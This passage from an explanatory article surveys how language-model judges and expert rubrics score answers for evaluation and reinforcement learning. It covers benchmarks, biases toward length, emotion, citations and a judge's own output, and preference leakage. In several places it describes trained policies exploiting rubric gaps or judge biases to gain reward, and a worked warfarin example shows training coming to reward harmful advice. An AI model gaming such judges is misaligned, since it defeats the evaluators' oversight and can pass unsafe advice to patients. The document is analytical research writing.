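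A reference is even less useful when a question has several good answers. The judges in *GPBam* compare a German law essay with a model solution and are told to credit a different line of reasoning only if it is legally sound. The model solution doesn't show whether it is, so the judges still need to know the law. The benchmark also tests the judges by having them grade, for example, the model solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives either one a good mark is responding to text that sounds legal.

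A reference answer sometimes does little to improve a model's judging. On the Polish appeal-board exam, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and still gave every paper nearly the same mark. The three models that took the exam probably also lacked some of the knowledge it required. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that they scored 70 to 74 on the exam's multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90.

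### Current scores and judges that search

Scores on *JudgeBench* have risen quickly, partly because newer models reason at length before they choose. In the original tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. The extra reasoning added 20 points on the reasoning questions, 17 on coding and less than five on knowledge, where the best score was only 67.5%. Longer reasoning can help a judge solve a logic puzzle, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned, such as a drug interaction.

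In January 2026, Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a page that tracks published results, listed scores of 83.9% for the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering and 74.0% for the version that doesn't. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' tests that spring reached about 96%. Differences in method are unlikely to explain most of the rise from GPT-4o's original 57%. A Stanford database still marks *JudgeBench* as unsaturated despite the scores near 96%.

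Search can also supply knowledge that a judge lacks, and it could help most with recent guidelines. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) presents over 100,000 annotated examples from medicine, law and academic review. Leading judges had trouble spotting subtle reasoning errors in its long texts. Judge-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to run several searches before giving a verdict, consistently beat judges that answered in a single turn. Because it had both special training and search, its lead doesn't show how much search contributed. A judge that searches also has to recognise which of the pages it finds are correct.

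### Features that don't track quality

A judge that can identify the right answer can still be swayed by other features of the answers. To measure this effect, a researcher takes a pair of answers the judge has already compared, changes a single feature of one answer, and has the judge compare them again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Verdicts can also change without any edit, so the researcher repeats the original comparison as a control.

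*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test six judges for twelve possible biases. A language model did the rewriting and was instructed to preserve the meaning. On mathematics and science questions, the judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts when nothing changed. When one answer was made longer but no better, they kept between 88% and 98%, and GPT-4o was the most consistent. Emotional wording had a much larger effect, with GPT-4o keeping only 70% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 keeping 66%. The judges generally marked emotional answers down, fearful ones most of all.

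Ye and colleagues tested invented citations on a different set of questions, with more closely matched pairs of answers. The judges changed some of their verdicts on these pairs even when neither answer was edited, so the effect of a citation has to be measured against that baseline. GPT-4-Turbo repeated 86% of its verdicts with no edit and 85% after a fake source was added to one answer, so the citation made almost no difference. The rate fell from 93% to 79% for GPT-4o and from 91% to 66% for ChatGPT. Fake books and quotations affected verdicts more than fake web addresses did, and some judges gave the citation as a reason for their choice.

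The twelve biases did not include confident wording or formatting. A researcher could test both with the same method, by changing "may help" to "will help" or moving the same sentences from paragraphs into a bulleted list. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier work in which tone biased judges, but results for length or emotion don't show how much confident wording or formatting would bias them.

Rewriting answers is artificial, so some researchers look for patterns in ordinary preference data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four open judges on scientific answers that cite sources. The SciArena dataset supplied 12,249 comparisons by researchers, and the ResearchQA dataset supplied 169 by annotators who had or were pursuing doctorates. Only the people could open the cited papers.

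The table shows regression estimates of how many percentage points the chance of choosing an answer changes when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on one feature, with the other features held constant. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: more varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
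| SciArena: more citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| ResearchQA: more varied sources | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| ResearchQA: greater length | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | – |

The judges differ from one another as well as from people. Skywork, the only one trained specifically for judging, showed no reliable preference for longer answers but strongly disfavoured answers with many citations. People marked ResearchQA answers down by about ten points when the citations didn't match the reference list, but the judges applied no comparable penalty.

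On ResearchQA, people favoured longer answers more strongly than any judge did. The longer answers may have been better, or the annotators may also have been impressed by length. The regression can't show which, because, as Hou and colleagues stress, it finds correlations. On SciArena, length had no significant effect on people's choices, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in the ResearchQA pairs and left its text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong papers lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges, although a link to the wrong paper is at least as bad as a wrong year for a reader who wants to check a claim. Wrong past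 years also lowered the judges' preference more than future years, which are plainly impossible. The judges evidently react to how a reference list looks, but it is doubtful that they check it.

Telling the judge to ignore a feature may not help. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction not to favour responses for their length, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

### A longer answer with a missing warning

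Suppose a man with advanced kidney disease and high potassium asks how to eat less salt. A short answer tells him to cook with herbs, lemon and vinegar, and to avoid salt substitutes, because many contain potassium chloride and could raise his potassium to a dangerous level. A longer answer has headings, a bulleted list of low-salt foods and a seven-day meal plan. Everything in the longer answer is true, but a dietitian would choose the short one because it warns him about salt substitutes, which are probably the first alternative to salt he'll see in the shop. The longer answer never mentions them.

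A judge could choose the long one for either reason. Let $s$ be the pull of its length and layout, and $w$ the weight the judge gives to the missing warning. With the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that it picks the long answer is

$$P(\text{long}) = \sigma(s - w)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $s = 1.5$ and that $w = 0.4$ for a judge that only vaguely recognises the danger. A researcher can change each cause separately. Rewriting the long answer as plain, compact text with the same advice sets $s$ to 0. Giving the judge a dietitian's reference answer that includes the warning raises $w$ to 3. These values give four results.

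| Chance of picking the answer without the warning | Long and formatted | Plain and compact |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 75% | 40% |
| Dietitian's reference | 18% | 5% |

Removing the formatting gives the right answer a slight majority, but the judge still has little information about why it is better. Adding the reference produces a clear verdict even with the formatting in place. Real judges may respond less clearly, and one that ignored the reference would stay near 75%. An agreement rate measured on the original pair couldn't show which problem a judge has. A developer needs to know, because buying references won't fix a judge that already has the information about potassium and still prefers the meal plan.

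### What a stronger judge improves

Stronger judges should have fewer gaps in their knowledge, and rising *JudgeBench* scores are good evidence that newer judges do. But the two answers in each *JudgeBench* pair come from the same model and differ mainly in correctness, so the pairs match the plain column of the table. They also have answer keys, which most expert advice lacks. Judges may improve more slowly at spotting omissions, since even GPT-5 Mini did little better than chance on the clinicians' questions in DeLucia and colleagues' study.

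There is less reason to expect that making a judge more capable will, by itself, stop style from swaying it. In Ye and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT kept 80% of its verdicts after an emotional rewrite, while the more capable GPT-4-Turbo kept 65%. There is more hope for length, which was only weakly related to the verdicts in Norman and colleagues' tests. How a developer trains the judge may matter more than its size. Skywork's judge and the Llama model that Hou and colleagues tested both have 70 billion parameters, but on ResearchQA only Llama significantly favoured longer answers. On SciArena, Skywork's judge penalised extra citations about six times as heavily as Llama did.

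## Expert-written rubrics applied by a model

A reference answer gives a judge one good answer to compare with. A rubric lists what any good answer to the question should contain and gives each item a weight. An expert writes the rubric once, and a judge then checks every answer the policy produces against it. If the rubric lists the signs of bleeding for a patient on warfarin, the judge only has to look for them in the answer, without working out that the patient needs to know them. Judges in DeLucia and colleagues' study missed omissions of this kind.

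### From four criteria to a policy update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward for reinforcement learning. Suppose the rubric for question $x$ has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

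Dividing by the total weight puts every question on the same scale from 0 to 1, whether its rubric has four criteria or twenty.

Suppose a pharmacist writes four criteria for the warfarin question, and the policy generates four answers. Answer A gives the familiar warning and the advice about paracetamol. Answer B adds the signs of bleeding. Answer C allows a few days of ibuprofen, but explains the bleeding risk and lists the signs. Answer D says only that ibuprofen is fine.

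| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to take ibuprofen | 10 | met | met | – | – |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 4 | met | met | met | – |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | – | met | met | – |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 | met | met | – | – |
| **Reward** | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Advantage in GRPO** | | +0.65 | +1.17 | −0.39 | −1.43 |

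Answer A gets (10 + 4 + 2)/20, or 0.80. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group, using their mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Answer A has a positive advantage, so training makes it more probable, even though it leaves out the signs of bleeding. Once the policy's average on this question rises above 0.80, the same answer will have a negative advantage, and training will make it less probable.

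The judge made all 16 yes-or-no checks needed to score this group, and the pharmacist's rubric can be reused whenever the question comes up again.

### HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months.

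Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and another that deducts 8 for recommending doubling the warfarin dose after a missed dose. About 30% of the criteria for the 3,474 conversations they used described content to avoid. The score is the net points divided by the total positive points available, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0.

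Separate criteria also show what kind of fault an answer has, which a preference label does not record. Agnoli and colleagues applied the rubrics to the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. Where physicians had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

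OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria and compared its decisions with physicians' on 60,896 examples. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on the criteria that physicians called met and on those they called unmet, then averages the two scores. Like kappa, macro-F1 is low for a grader that always gives the more common verdict.

GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. It ranked in the top half of physicians in six themes and never in the bottom third. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

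That is a low bar, since physicians often disagreed even about a single criterion. The check also covered only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general requirements that recur across many conversations, such as containing no factual errors. It didn't cover the criteria physicians wrote for a single conversation, like the one about doubling a warfarin dose. Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical training, nevertheless relied on GPT-4.1 for all 41,180 criteria in their study.

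The specific criteria are probably easier to apply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with up to 30 rubric decisions for each answer, reports a macro-F1 of 0.83 between its own judge and physicians, compared with HealthBench's 0.71, though the comparison is loose because the languages, judges and cases all differ. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a study of simulated consultations, similarly found that when two actors played the same patient, rankings based on case-specific criteria were more reproducible than several of the rankings based on broad ratings.

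### Rubrics against plain scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a judge model gives a better reward when it scores answers with a rubric than without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the plain version, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the reference version, it also received a good answer to the same question.

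They used the rubric in two ways. The judge either checked each criterion separately, and the formula above added up the results, or it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score did better overall. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, although they are easier to inspect.

For one comparison they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rows use the single score.

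| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain judge score | 23.9% |
| Judge score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics improved on the plain score by 11 points, but on the score with a reference answer by only 3. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version significantly surpasses the reference score, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points.

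HealthBench also favours rubric training because it grades answers against the same kind of criteria, written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluations, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A test with an answer key avoids both problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, rubric training beat training on plain scores by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. For both policies, models wrote the training rubrics from reference answers.

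Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most, though their results don't follow that pattern consistently. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With the 14-billion-parameter version, it scored 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

### Law, finance, consulting and physics

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. They placed each criterion on a six-level scale, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then picked a number within that level. Each criterion had to test only one thing and contain all the information needed to check it. The experts also had to avoid overlapping criteria, which would make an answer lose points twice for the same mistake.

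An independent expert later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which shows that few were wrong. But a second expert might not have written the same list, because approving a criterion is easier than thinking of it.

Applying the criteria caused more disagreement than approving them. On 101 tasks, two experts graded the same answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.59. The average kappa between each model and the two experts was 0.61 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for o4-mini and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on macro-F1, 0.81 to 0.80. The better models were therefore about as reliable as a second expert at applying the criteria.

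Experts agreed far more closely in *ProfBench* by Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025). The benchmark has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting that each require a report of several pages. When two more annotators from the same field repeated 1,127 of the checks, the kappa for the group was 0.91. Agreement was probably higher because many of the criteria concern whether a report contains a particular fact or inference, such as that breaking a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. *PRBench* also has criteria for practical usefulness and the handling of uncertainty, which leave more room for opinion.

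The model judges performed worse than the *ProfBench* experts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2 out of 100 on macro-F1 minus a penalty for favouring particular models' answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 1.5 points lower, but judging the benchmark with it cost $0.50 instead of $41.46. A developer might accept the lower score for training, which needs far more checks than a benchmark does.

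Writing the rubrics was the slow part. An annotator spent 10 to 20 hours on each *ProfBench* task, including devising the question, writing 15 to 60 criteria and grading three answers. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. At that pace, rubrics for the 10,000 questions that *ProMedical* prepared for reinforcement learning would take at least 100,000 hours. Shorter rubrics for simpler questions would take much less time, but the total would still be large.

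### Can a model write the rubric?

In the table from Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics written by a model scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' own. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that experts needn't write the criteria. However, the model worked from a clinician-approved answer, so clinicians still supplied the medical knowledge. Without that answer, the score fell to 32.0%.

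*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers from general chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Model judges then picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one.

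| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. More compute didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, compared with about 58% with any rubric of its own.

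Generated rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. In one case, a user asked what 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the generated one checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. In another, the user wanted code to convert every possible SQL query into another format. The human rubric required the answer to say that this is unrealistic, while the generated one required specific programming tools that the user hadn't mentioned.

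The gap is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is also why some judges scored below 50% without a rubric. The benchmark has no section for medicine or law, but a model that overlooks a missing interest rate when it writes a rubric may well overlook a missing drug history, which is a similar omission.

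*Health-SCORE* is a compromise that reuses criteria experts have already written. Yang and colleagues took the physicians' criteria from HealthBench's health data tasks, such as turning a conversation into a clinical note, and grouped them by meaning. A criterion against inventing laboratory results and another about preserving a patient's details became part of a general rule against making up clinical information. Two experts helped refine the groups over several weeks, leaving 29 reusable criteria.

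For each new conversation, a language model rates how relevant each criterion is and keeps 11 or 12 of the 29 on average. The judge then checks the answer against those. A met criterion counts +1, or −1 if it describes a fault, and the reward is the average. Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 on held-out HealthBench conversations with this selection and 0.05 when every criterion applied to every conversation.

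Policies trained this way did better than those trained on a generic list or on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and came close to those trained on the physicians' original criteria. They also led on CSEDB, a separate Chinese clinical benchmark with its own rubrics. This result is more convincing because the reusable criteria came from HealthBench.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, the model had to turn a parent's account of a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The untrained Qwen3-32B added a bulging eardrum that nobody had reported. The trained model kept to the facts, and its score rose from −0.25 to 0.82. Faithfulness to a record is an easy rule to reuse, but a judge could not learn from any general rule in the list that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

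### What a rubric leaves open

The score ignores anything the criteria don't cover. An answer to the warfarin question could meet all four of the pharmacist's criteria, add that the patient should stop her warfarin until her back feels better, and still score 1.00. The pharmacist could add a criterion forbidding that advice, but she can't anticipate every mistake, and a policy in training can learn to exploit the gaps. Models may be even worse at anticipating mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common errors from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2%, the same as with those criteria included. Some requirements may also be difficult or impossible to put in writing, as *JudgmentBench* suggests of legal work.

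A weighted sum also scores each criterion independently of the others. Answer C earns 0.40 for explaining the danger of ibuprofen, even though it recommends the drug. That did little harm in a group with two good answers. But if the policy writes one answer like C and three like D, the mean falls to 0.10, C's advantage becomes +1.73, and training teaches the policy to recommend ibuprofen with a list of warning signs.

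Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, deal with this by marking some criteria as essential and giving zero reward to any answer that fails one. Answer C would then score the same as D, and the policy would learn nothing from a group with no better answer. Their method, which includes several other changes, beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average. The tasks involved images and had model-written rubrics, so the results are weak evidence about medicine. Essential criteria also have to be right, because a good answer that fails a mistaken one gets no reward.

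Experts can agree on the criteria and still differ on the weights. Suppose one answer tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen and lists the signs of bleeding, while another tells her to avoid it and suggests paracetamol. With the pharmacist's weights, they score 0.70 and 0.60. A colleague might argue that a patient in pain with no alternative will take the ibuprofen anyway, and so lower the weight for the signs of bleeding from 4 to 3 and raise the weight for suggesting an alternative from 2 to 5. The scores become 0.59 and 0.68, and training now favours the second answer. Averaging the two sets of weights would produce a single score for each answer without resolving the disagreement. Weights may matter less in practice than this example suggests, since Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. But their judge gave one overall score, so it could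 still have weighted some criteria more than others without the labels.

With that freedom, judges in *RubricBench* sometimes noted that an answer failed a required criterion but chose it anyway because it explained things better. Adding up the points in code prevents this, although the judge can still be wrong about any criterion.

When a criterion is vague, the judge needs the same expert knowledge it would need without a rubric. *Health-SCORE* has one criterion that requires "the correct differential diagnoses" and another that requires the latest clinical guidelines. Neither specifies the diagnoses or the guidelines, so the judge has to know them.

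Judges also tend to give credit too easily when a criterion is loose. In *MetaRubric* by Fan and Yoon (2026), a patient with a stent asked how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The policy said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge credited it. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever each one needed to meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Any traces that GPT-5.5 failed to remove would inflate the first pair of figures, but probably not by enough to explain them.

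One such mistake can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the pharmacist's first criterion had read "considers whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin". Answer C considers this before reaching the wrong conclusion, so a judge could reasonably award it the 10 points. C's reward would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, above the warning's 0.80, and its advantage would rise from −0.39 to +0.57.

For each criterion, Fan and Yoon have the judge score whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. They also reword criteria during training, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Rewording the pharmacist's criterion in the same way requires someone who knows that the patient should not take ibuprofen.

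## Errors and preferences shared by judge and trained model

If the judge and the policy make the same error about ibuprofen, a loosely worded rubric criterion won't expose it. Judge and policy often have a lot in common. They may be the same model, come from the same company, or have been trained on the same textbooks and websites, and each connection affects the judge's verdicts differently.

Suppose GPT-4o is judging answers to the warfarin question. It shows self-preference if it overrates an answer because GPT-4o wrote it, and preference leakage if it overrates an answer from a small model that learned to write by copying GPT-4o. Both are biases towards an author, and they can decide which of two equally correct answers wins. Correlated errors are mistakes about content that the judge shares with the model it is judging. For example, GPT-4o and a model from an unrelated company might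 both have wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and GPT-4o would then approve the other model's bad advice whatever its style.

### Judges and their own answers

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles and then chose between their own summaries and those of another model or a person. The researchers had no human ratings of these summaries but could compare the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 55% of the time. If they shared a standard of quality, the two figures would add up to 100%. The sum was above 100% for every pair of models in the study. This shows that each judge's standard suited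 its own writing, but it doesn't show which judge was closer to a human reader.

Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether the judges could recognise their own summaries, which GPT-4 did with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the fine-tuned versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured summaries labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The researchers stop short of claiming that recognition causes self-preference. The judges were also crude by current standards, since GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

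To separate bias from a deserved preference, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, added outside judges. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 voted on each pair of answers, and the researchers used the result as an estimate of true quality. The bias is then the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside judges give them:

$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{own}} - w_{\text{outside}}$$

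In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's higher figure does not suggest a bias toward its own answers. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, chose its own answers in 93.0% of comparisons with the same Llama model, and the outside judges chose them in 92.4%.

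The outside judges are an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63% for the stronger model).

Chen and colleagues found much less bias in larger models. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, the bias was 41.7 points for the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a high score can come from incompetence as well as favouritism. A judge that guesses gives its own answers a win rate of about 50%. If those answers deserve to win 8% of the time, as a tiny model's might against a large one, the judge's measured bias is 42 points even though it doesn't favour itself.

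*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equally rated ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

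LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Of the twenty models, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to zero. Seven of the twenty failed a basic test because they picked the better of two answers less than 80% of the time when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Of the 13 that passed, six clearly favoured their own answers, four were clearly biased against them and three showed little bias.

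So "judges prefer their own answers" is no longer a safe generalisation, at least for general questions. The measurement still depends on how GPT-5 and Gemini classify answers as equal in quality, though three human experts agreed with their classification of 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline includes each pair of outside answers in both roles, so a preference for bulleted lists cancels out within it, and a judge that both likes and writes lists would still get a positive score. The breakdown by type of question is also unreliable. It gives one Qwen model a bias of at least 0.33 on three types that make up 86% of the questions, but the model's overall bias is 0.124.

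A simple change to the prompt reduced self-preference bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly preferred their own answers. The models compared each pair of answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. In the same test, asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

Self-preference does less damage in preference training than these figures suggest, because the policy often writes both answers. Suppose the judge is a copy of the policy and adds the same bonus $b$ to everything the policy writes. The bonus disappears from the comparison:

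$$(r_1 + b) - (r_2 + b) = r_1 - r_2$$

The bonus cancels out in GRPO too, because it raises the group's average by the same amount. The bias matters more in datasets that mix answers from several models, because the judge's own answers will win too often and the policy will learn to imitate them. It also matters if the bonus is larger for answers that sound more like the judge. Chen and colleagues found some support for this when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same catchy style. The bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so much of it seems to depend on style. A policy's answers to one question can also vary in style, so the bonus may differ between them.

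### Preference leakage

Developers often have a strong model write example answers and fine-tune a smaller model on them. They may then use the same strong model, or a closely related one, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates the smaller model's results.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both to write training data and to judge. All three models answered the same 30,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included other models' answers. One Mistral student, for example, learned from its teacher GPT-4o, and another learned from Gemini. The students then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions)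 and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). When two students were compared, both of their teachers judged whose answers were better.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $M_i$ be the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - M_i}{M_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - M_j}{M_j}\right]$$

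On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The two relative differences average 18.4%.

When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates, here 18.3 percentage points. Each judge picked its own student as the winner. The score doesn't measure which judge was more accurate, but a separate comparison with human annotators on 100 questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least.

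| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. The last row shows almost no leakage, so the effect doesn't hold for all teachers and students. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that their students were hard to tell apart. Both judges may also have shared a bias, which the score would not detect because it measures only disagreement between them.

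Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data and, separately, the training method. They did this only with Mistral students and training data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation or method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge's student wrote them, same questions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
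| Judge's student wrote them, new questions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Judge from the same series as the writer | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge from another series of the same family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's choices | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote a new set of answers, and a fresh Mistral model learned from those. Most of the leakage remained after this extra step. A developer who trains on a public dataset may not know which model's answers were used to train the model that wrote it.

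Using a related model as the judge reduced leakage more. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series as the writers, showed less than half the leakage. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, older models from the same families, showed only 2.8%. But they were the weakest judges, and a judge that often guesses pulls both students' win rates towards 50%, which lowers the leakage score. Their low score is therefore weak evidence that an older model from the same family makes a fair judge.

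The DPO row is closest to preference training. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then only chose between two answers to each question, and DPO trained Mistral on those choices. Leakage averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when Mistral was trained to copy whole answers. This makes sense because a preference label records only which answer was chosen, while a full answer contains its author's tone, layout and favourite phrases.

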